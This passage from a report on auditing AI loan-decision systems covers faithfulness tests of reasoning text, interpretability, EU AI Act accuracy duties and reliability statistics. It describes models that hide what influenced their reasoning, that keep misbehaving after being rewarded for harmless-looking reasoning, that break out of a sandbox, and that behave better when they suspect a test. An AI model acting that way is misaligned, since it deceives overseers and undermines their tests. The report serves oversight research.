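| The question's data field lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for expert opinion probably arises because the word search counted any mention of a professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one method and seventh with the other, although Young considers the ranking of models stable across the two. The wording of the hints may affect the results as much as the choice of method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in this experiment and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an update to the model.

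The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. By a rough word count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A loan officer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence disclosed in the reasoning text.

Newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that reasoning text from GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than text from GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are a reason to repeat the hint experiment for every new model, though neither comes from that experiment.

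### Influences nobody planted

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh because it confuses an incomplete account with a false one. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Letting the model generate more text raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings.

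This is a good objection to calling the model's text a fabrication. It is less useful to a lender, because Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation of the main elements of the decision. If a branch manager's remark in the file changed the decision, an explanation that described the applicant's debts but omitted the remark would be inadequate, even if every sentence in it was true.

More seriously, the test covers only the influences that the tester thought to plant. A model that acknowledges most planted hints may still leave out other influences on its answer, including other kinds of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions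 without any hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to fit.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for influences that testers did not plant, and tries it on loan decisions. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the outcome. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it. The tester runs the model under test on both versions and looks for features that shift its decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain. A feature counts as hidden if the tested model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

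In one study, seven models assessed 2,500 artificial loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly two to three percentage points without saying so, and three favoured applicants whose files suggested good English.

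This method suits outside auditors because they do not need access to the model's weights or have to trust its explanations. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85 per cent of the cases. It can find only features that someone has proposed, and a rewritten application may differ from the original in more than the intended feature. Hidden influences are not always unlawful or unfair, so someone still has to judge each one.

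### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual test checks whether a model's explanation of its answer matches its behaviour. The tester prompts the model for a change to the input that would have changed its answer, makes that change, and runs the model again in a new conversation that does not include the earlier answer. The explanation is valid if the answer changes, and minimal if no smaller change to the input would have changed it.

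Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each prediction task had two to four inputs, with fewer than 2,000 possible combinations. They ran seven models on every combination, so they knew the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse each prediction.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the proposed change nearly always worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid changes every time, but they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by 16 to 50 per cent of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house in 46 per cent of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 3 per cent of answers gave the smallest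 change that would have worked.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Model instability does not seem to be the cause, because in a check on one model, 91 per cent of failed explanations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

Either kind of explanation could mislead a refused applicant. "You would have been accepted with no debts and twice the income" may be true but gives her little help in deciding what to do. "You would have been accepted with debts of €8,800 instead of €9,000" is useful only if it is true. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so a provider would have to repeat the test on its current model.

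When real applications include letters and bank statements, a tester cannot try every possible change. The tester can still check whether a proposed change alters the model's decision, and can show that it is too large by finding a smaller one, but cannot prove that no smaller one exists. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a third measure, the overlap between the model's edits and the evidence that people marked as relevant. This overlap is a better measure of whether the model reasons like a person than of whether its explanation is faithful. If a model refused an applicant for a reason no person would give, a faithful explanation should score poorly.

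As a safer option, the lender can use ordinary software to change the debts wherever they appear, rerun the model several times (its answers may vary), and report the result. The letter would then describe an experiment instead of relying on the model's prediction about itself.

### Evidence from inside the model

Internal analysis examines the network itself instead of relying on what the model writes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary derivation, but analysis of the network showed that it had started from 4 and made up an intermediate value that led to it.

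Much of this work concerns neurons, small units in the network that each produce a number for every token. Many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated concepts, so researchers often trained a second model to separate those concepts and studied that model instead. This complicates an audit because the second model only approximates the one that made the decision. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can trace the causes of an output through about as few neurons as features learned by a second model.

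In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

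*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it seems to have two separate functions only if its output is ignored. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

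None of these percentages measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. A reader may know 90 per cent of the words in a contract and still be unsure what it requires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, come closer to measuring behaviour. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the main neuron layers of one Qwen model, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, switched each neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The replacements repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

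That is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what single neurons do when strongly active. An explanation of a refusal would also have to show how the many neurons involved worked together, and larger models have more of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post on 23 open models, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

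For now, internal analysis is more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for explaining a whole decision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to understand models completely to catching and investigating unwanted behaviour.

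An auditor of the lender's model could look for neurons that respond to religion, switch them off and rerun the refused applications. If some refusals became approvals, that would be evidence that religion had played a part, even if the written reasons did not mention it. If no decisions changed, religion might still have played a part, because other neurons might carry the same information. The auditor would also need the model's weights, which a lender that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

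### What a standard could require

Barez and colleagues propose that anyone who presents reasoning text as an explanation should report faithfulness tests alongside it. They don't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so there is no basis yet for a pass mark in a standard. A standard could still set requirements for labels, test reports and records, which an assessor can check today.

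A labelling requirement might read: "Each explanation shall state whether the model wrote it before or after its answer, or whether it reports a test of the model, and whether anyone has tested it for faithfulness." This would discourage people from treating fluent text as proof. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 research papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7 per cent relied on the text being faithful in their methods or safety arguments. However, loan officers may stop noticing a label they see on every file. Marking a letter "untested" also does not meet a lender's duty to give the reasons "actually applied", because the label does not make the explanation true.

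A standard could also require providers to publish their faithfulness rates on hint and counterfactual tests. Because the rates depend heavily on the method, providers would need to report each one with the model version, the hints, the number of answers the hints changed, how faithfulness was judged and which text was judged. The tests should use tasks like those the system does in practice. For a lender, a suitable hint might be a note in the loan file saying that a senior manager favours refusal.

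A well-documented rate could still mislead, because a provider might train its model to mention only the usual hints. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning text learned to produce it while continuing to misbehave. An assessor could make it harder to train for the test by choosing the hints and keeping them secret. In lending, paired applications that differ only in religion, sex or another protected characteristic would test for the influences that matter most, even if the model's reasoning never mentions them.

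Ordinary software can record a model's sources and tool use, so the accuracy of these records does not depend on the model's account of itself. For each decision, the lender would log the model version, its instructions, the documents it received, and every search, calculation or database query, along with the results. An officer could then trace a debt figure to a bank statement, and an auditor could rerun the decision without the career-break letter to see whether the letter had affected the outcome.

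On their own, such logs show what information the model had but not what influenced it. They also cannot reveal a preference the model learned in training. Keeping copies of bank statements creates a privacy risk as well. The lender's records would be more useful if it used the language model only to extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents, and made the decision with a scorecard that people can read in full.

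## What reliability requirements ask for

Reliability requirements address faults that can remain even when a system's decisions are well explained. A lender could explain every refusal truthfully and clearly while its model predicts repayment badly or stops working on busy days. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. NIST uses this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework. The definition applies to pumps as well as credit models because whoever writes the specification sets the required performance, time interval and conditions.

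### Completing the definition

The specification has to state the function, what counts as failure, the period and the conditions. A pump maker might promise 50 litres a minute for 8,000 hours in clean water between 5 and 40 °C, and count anything below 45 litres a minute as a failure. If the maker omits the water temperature, a buyer whose pump breaks at 60 °C cannot tell whether it was unreliable. The general definition of software reliability, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* reproduces on a website about software quality, likewise refers to specified functions, conditions and a period.

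Failure is the hardest of these to specify for a model that makes predictions. A single repaid loan does not show that a score was wrong, so the lender needs one definition of failure for individual scores and another for the model as a whole.

| To be specified | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Estimate the probability of default within two seconds for every complete application |
| Failure of a single score | No score, a late score, or a score based on a field the software misread |
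| Failure of the model | Among at least 5,000 loans granted in a year, the share that default differs from the average score by more than one percentage point |
| Period | One year from the installation of each version |
| Conditions | Personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000 to residents of one country, with up to 300 applications an hour |

Using 5,000 loans makes it unlikely that chance will decide the result. If the average score is 5 per cent, the standard error of the default rate among 5,000 loans is about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of one percentage point would rarely occur by chance. This assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession.

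A borrower can also take four years to default on a four-year loan, so the lender won't have the full result until long after the year ends. That is probably too slow for the ISO/IEC drafting rules, which require a reasonably short test. The lender could instead run the model on older loans whose outcome it knows, or count missed payments in the first six months as an early sign of default.

A buyer has most reason to be suspicious of the stated conditions. If the contract excludes years when unemployment is above 6 per cent, a model that goes wrong in every recession may never count as failing. A reliability claim is useful to a buyer only if the stated conditions match the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use, which engineers call its operational profile.

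### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 supplies part of this specification for high-risk systems. The function follows from the system's intended purpose, which the provider states. The period is the system's whole lifecycle, during which it must perform consistently. The conditions include errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and does not define how much error counts as failure.

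The provider's instructions for use must declare the accuracy metrics and the levels achieved, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness as well. In its request for standards, the European Commission wants providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider therefore chooses the metric, but because the Commission reads accuracy as the capability to perform the task, the metric would have to measure whether the model separates borrowers who will repay from those who won't. A provider could not justify a metric merely by showing that the model scores well on it.

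"Consistently" can be read in two ways. Suppose the lender's model catches 60 per cent of defaulters at first and 50 per cent three years later. Under a strict reading, the fall itself breaches Article 15, while under a looser one the model still complies if 50 per cent is an appropriate level. The looser reading seems more workable, because borrowers change and no model performs identically every year, but it requires someone to have decided what level is appropriate.

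Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A factory press can be made safe by stopping it, but a credit model has no obvious safe state, because refusing everyone during a fault would harm good applicants and approving everyone would harm the lender. The closest equivalent is to pass each application to a loan officer who can decide without the score.

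A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Machine-learning researchers usually study these as part of robustness, so a test report on "robustness" may cover something different from what the law means by the word. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to bridge this gap between legal terms and research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

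Systems that keep learning after they reach the market have an additional duty. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A credit model can create such a loop in a few steps:

1. The model overestimates the risk of people who recently changed jobs, and the lender refuses most of them.
2. The lender never learns that many of them would have repaid.
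3. The next round of training therefore includes few job-changers who repaid, and the model has little evidence to correct its estimate.

A lender can break the loop by granting a small random sample of the loans that the model would narrowly refuse, and training on the results. This leads to some extra defaults but provides data the lender cannot get otherwise. If a provider retrains the model once a year and issues a new version, the same loop would still form, but the duty as worded may not apply because the model on the market is not itself learning.

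### Which European draft covers accuracy and robustness

Providers need the harmonised standards to know what is appropriate, but even the reference number of the relevant draft changed during 2026. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness in February, while Part 1 covered transparency, human oversight and logging. The working group had dealt with the last objections to Part 2 in late January and was about to send the text to the European Commission.

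The committee then split the series into more parts. The May 2026 draft of Part 1 covers only logging. Transparency and human oversight became Parts 2 and 3, accuracy is now prEN 18229-4, and robustness is prEN 18229-5. The German standards institute, DIN, dates the accuracy and robustness projects from 4 August 2026, which is why neither was on Luxembourg's July list.

Some sources still use the old label. DIN's entry for prEN 18229-2 has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2. A provider should therefore check a draft's summary as well as its number and title.

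Little is public about the content of either draft. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 in the same general terms it uses for the transparency draft, but with accuracy as the subject. DIN gives no summary of Part 5. ETUC's newsletter described the combined February draft in almost the same words as StandICT.eu uses for Part 4, so the new parts probably reuse text from that draft.

The standards are unlikely to arrive on time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the start of the legal duties was also postponed by 16 months, to December 2027.

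A standard for every sector will have particular trouble with robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. For the lender, "robust" might mean that the ranking of applicants stays the same despite typing errors on an online form, or that the predicted default rate still holds in a recession, and a model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

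In its request, the Commission acknowledges that standards cannot cover every purpose, but it requires them to offer at least a range of technical options that providers can assess for their own system. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the standards planned in late 2025 did not yet offer that much detail. The paper proposes a layered framework so that tests can depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

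### The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059

International standards already offer a vocabulary for these properties. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts a general software quality model to AI. The current edition dates from 2023, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European standard in 2024. The page for CEN's *Software engineering* (2025) includes a free sample of the draft second edition, which shows how the model will look. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date.

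The draft lists reliability as one of nine characteristics of product quality and divides it into five properties. The lender's program would show faultlessness by working correctly on ordinary forms, availability by running when officers need it, fault tolerance by continuing to work when it loses its database connection, and recoverability by restoring its data after a crash. The fifth property, robustness, is an addition for AI. The draft defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". No tester can try all circumstances, so a requirement based on this definition would have to list the ones to test.

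In ISO/IEC 25059, functional correctness, which means giving correct results with the needed precision, is part of functional suitability rather than reliability. A lender whose contract requires only "reliability according to ISO/IEC 25059" could therefore receive a program that never crashes but predicts repayment badly. The contract should name functional correctness separately.

The draft notes that AI systems usually do not give correct results in every observed circumstance. This supports defining failure over many loans, as the lender does. The draft also adds functional adaptability, which covers a system's ability to use new data or the results of its earlier actions. It warns that more adaptability is not always better, since a system's previous choices can make unhelpful outcomes more likely, as in the lender's feedback loop.

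The stated aim of ISO/IEC 25059 is to provide consistent terms and a list that organisations can use to check whether their requirements are complete. The measures are in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, which ISO is also revising. Another project, ISO/IEC 26582, would set out how to assess conformity for functional correctness. According to ETUC, it was open for voting as a new proposal until April 2026.

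### Performance measures and ISO/IEC 4213

The published edition of ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), is a Technical Specification on measuring how well classifiers perform. The free opening part of its contents list shows that it covers the conditions for a fair test before any formulas. The headings include representative data, separate test data, information leakage and ground truth.

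Leakage means that the model gets information in the test that it would not have in use. For example, the lender's records may include a field for "sent to debt collectors", which staff fill in only after a default. A model that uses this field will look almost perfect on past loans but be useless on new applications. Ground truth is the correct answer that the tester compares each output with. Here it is whether the borrower defaulted, which the lender knows only for loans it granted.

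Measures of classification generally start from four counts. Suppose the lender tests its model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 10 per cent (refuse) | 300 | 900 |
| Score of 10 per cent or below (grant) | 200 | 8,600 |

Several common measures follow from this table:

- Statistical accuracy is the share of correct decisions: (300 + 8,600) / 10,000 = 89 per cent.
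- Recall is the share of defaulters that the model catches: 300 / 500 = 60 per cent.
- Precision is the share of refusals that would have defaulted: 300 / 1,200 = 25 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of good borrowers that the model accepts: 8,600 / 9,500 = about 91 per cent.

A model that approved everyone would have a higher statistical accuracy, at 95 per cent. The lender's shareholders care about recall, while applicants care more about specificity, because it shows how many good borrowers the model turns away. Lowering the limit from 10 to 8 per cent would raise recall and lower specificity, if it changed them at all, so declaring only one of these measures would show only one side of the trade-off.

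A model is calibrated if a score of 14 per cent means a 14 per cent risk of default. This matters to a loan officer who has to interpret the score, but none of these four measures tests it. The tester checks it by grouping borrowers with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share who defaulted.

ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will succeed the 2022 document as a full International Standard, adding models that predict quantities, form groups or make recommendations. ISO/IEC registered the draft in May 2026. Like the 2022 edition, it covers how to measure performance, so a provider will still have to find out elsewhere whether 60 per cent recall is enough. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

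### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent accidents. It bases the required level of reliability on the risk. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, has to be bought, but engineers widely reproduce its central figures. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures, meaning failures that stop the protection from working when it is needed.

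| Level | Protection needed at most once a year: probability that it fails when needed | Protection needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high about once in ten years, and the plant's owner can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which is in the range for SIL 2. If a school opened next door and the tolerable rate fell to once in 50,000 years, the limit would be 0.0002 and the system would need SIL 3.

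Article 15 contains no such calculation for converting the harm of a wrongful refusal into a permitted error rate, and people still disagree about who should do it. The lender cannot use a SIL from IEC 61508 either, because that standard covers physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment.

The scheme is harder to apply to software than to hardware. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a valve or relay will break. Software fails whenever an input triggers a programming fault, rather than through wear. IEC 61508 therefore requires developers to use methods that prevent and find such faults, and recommends stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. These methods rely heavily on tracing each piece of a program to a written requirement.

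A trained model is even harder to check because nobody wrote a requirement for each of its several million parameters, so a reviewer has little to trace. Its error rates are also far above the limits in the table. For example, a warehouse truck whose camera and neural network miss one person in 200 would miss someone every ten hours on average if it met 20 people an hour. If every miss is dangerous, that is 0.1 dangerous failures an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

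### Bringing AI into functional safety

ISO and IEC first addressed this problem in *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), published as TR 5469. It is a Technical Report, so it sets no requirements, but the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Comments on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development in July.

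According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of the earlier report. It applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. It distinguishes three ways AI can relate to safety functions, and the warehouse truck can illustrate each one.

In one design, a neural network steers the truck while a conventional laser scanner cuts the power if anything comes within a metre. The scanner is the safety function, so engineers can assign it a SIL in the usual way. The network needs no SIL as long as it cannot interfere with the scanner. A developer who wants to use AI before the series is finished will probably find this design the easiest to defend.

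AI can also help design, develop or check a safety function, for instance by writing the scanner's control program. The finished program contains no AI, and engineers can review it like any other. They still need to know how far to trust the tool, because a tool that both writes and tests a program may overlook the same fault at both steps.

The remaining design makes the neural network the safety function, so the truck stops for a person only if the network recognises them. Developers have to show that a learned function fails rarely enough for its SIL, although they cannot trace its behaviour to written requirements. For a truck that meets 20 people an hour, even SIL 1 would allow at most one dangerous miss in two million encounters.

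## Measuring reliability by testing and proof

A maker that claims its truck has at most one dangerous miss in two million encounters has to support the claim with evidence. Two million encounters without a miss would not be enough, because a truck that misses people twice as often would still have a 14 per cent chance of completing them without a miss. Testers need to know how much successful testing supports a claim, and when the amount needed is impractical.

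### Counting tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that a system fails a single test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

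n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests. A useful shortcut for small p is n ≈ 3/p.

The lender could use this method to check how often its software bases a score on misread fields. If clerks check the fields the software read against 2,995 past applications and find no mistakes, the lender can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one application in 1,000 is scored on misread fields. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 applications. The lender has to choose its plan before testing, because a tester who continues until the results look good will eventually get such results, even from a bad system.

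The 95 per cent confidence level means that this procedure would approve a bad system at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular system is good is different, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for any period without failure should expect a 50 per cent chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing.

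### Claims that testing cannot support

When a claim concerns failures per hour, the evidence is counted in hours of operation instead of tests. The truck would need to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous miss to support a rate of one miss per 100,000 hours, the least demanding limit in the scheme of safety integrity levels. Running day and night, one truck would take 34 years to do this, and 100 trucks would take about four months.

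Civil aircraft have a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting it by testing would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or some 342,000 years. The target is more reasonable than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

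*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways to shorten reliability testing. Running many copies at once does not shorten it enough. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

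Engineers can also predict a program's reliability from how fast it improves as they remove its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

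Testing reveals the frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also considered other evidence, such as a development method's record. If ten projects used a method and all met their target, an observer with no other information should give the next project only a 92 per cent chance of meeting its target.

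Systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test cases quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years, instead of more than a million years, if each test took a tenth of a second. The lender's situation is similar because its model can score 3,000 old applications in minutes. But Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether each answer is correct can take much longer than producing it. If a clerk needs five minutes per application, the lender's check takes about 250 hours.

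### Assumptions that AI can break

The calculation assumes that tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, that the system does not change, and that someone can judge each result correctly. All of these assumptions can fail for AI systems.

Tests that look separate may all check for the same weakness. Suppose the lender makes its 2,995 test forms by changing names and amounts on 100 real ones. If the software misreads a certain kind of payslip, it will probably do so in every copy of that form. If the copies always pass or fail together, the lender has in effect run only 100 tests, which rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

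The operational profile can also change. Suppose the software misreads one in 2,000 forms from salaried applicants and one in 100 from the self-employed. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, it misreads about one form in 1,000. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 40 per cent, it misreads more than four in 1,000, even though the software is unchanged. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from or was tested on and the data it meets in use.

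A recession is harder to deal with, because applicants with the same income and debts may then be more likely to default. Reweighting old results for a new mix of applicants cannot correct for that. Bisconti and Galisai note that even small shifts in data can cause large drops in performance. The problem predates AI. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of the same operating system varied greatly between sites.

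AI systems also change often. The lender may retrain its decision trees every year, and a company that rents out a language model may update it at any time. Strictly, a test record applies only to the version tested, because fixing one fault can introduce a worse one. Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that server load and rounding can cause this even when deliberate randomness is set to zero.

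The check for failures may be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using tools) handles customer requests. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key. A check can also miss real failures. If the lender's clerks notice only half of the misread fields, the lender needs 5,990 applications without a detected failure, rather than 2,995, to support the same claim.

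### Models that suspect a test

A language model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's model would stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Its output also mentioned suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

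Much of this improvement may be real, since a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. But if suspicion improves its behaviour, running more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects nine tests in ten. Only about 300 of 2,995 passes would then show how it behaves without suspicion, and they would support a failure rate of one in 100, not one in 1,000. Testers can't easily correct for this, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

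A language model is less likely to recognise a test that resembles ordinary work. A lender could mix test files into the daily queue, using real documents and the usual tools, and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in formal tests. The lender's decision trees cannot recognise a test on their own, but a dishonest provider could add a detector for test data, like the one Slack and colleagues used to fool explanation programs.

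### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, so the lender's trees fall outside its scope. Part 1, a Technical Report by ISO/IEC (2021), divides assessment methods into three kinds. A lender that used a neural network could apply all of them:

- Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets under normal and changed conditions. The lender might blank out one field on 5,000 old applications and see how many more defaulters the network misses.
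- Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.
- Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. Loan officers might use the network in one branch for a month and report where it struggles. Another branch might reach different conclusions, because these methods include subjective assessments.

According to the report, each method covers only part of robustness, so testers usually combine them. CEN-CENELEC adopted Part 1 as a European technical report in December 2023.

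Part 3 will cover statistical methods in more detail. ISO/IEC had closed voting on the draft by June 2026 but still listed it as under development. The December 2025 draft requires organisations to document the intended domain of use, meaning the range of inputs the network is meant to handle, and to set thresholds before the assessment. Testers must examine each disturbance separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations, such as a form with both a blank field and a typing error.

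The draft describes several ways to measure the effect. One is to compare performance on normal and disturbed data. Another is to use pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance and count how often the network responds wrongly. If the disturbance should leave the output unchanged, the tester can do this without knowing the correct answers. For example, a misspelt street name should not affect an applicant's score, and the tester can check this without knowing whether she will repay.

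For rare failures, the draft suggests simulation methods such as multi-level splitting. Suppose a typing error has to lower a score by 4 points to turn a refusal into an approval. The tester first estimates how often random errors lower the score by 1 point, then how often errors that have gone that far reach 2 points, and so on up to 4, and multiplies these probabilities. If each of the four is one in 30, the estimate is one in 810,000, and the tester gets it without waiting for such a rare error to occur by chance. The estimate's accuracy still depends on how well the simulated errors match those that people make.

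### Proving that a small change cannot alter a decision

If a statistical test makes 2,995 random small changes to an application and none alters the decision, this supports the claim that fewer than one such change in 1,000 would alter it. Formal methods, covered in Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023), can prove that no change within the range would alter the decision.

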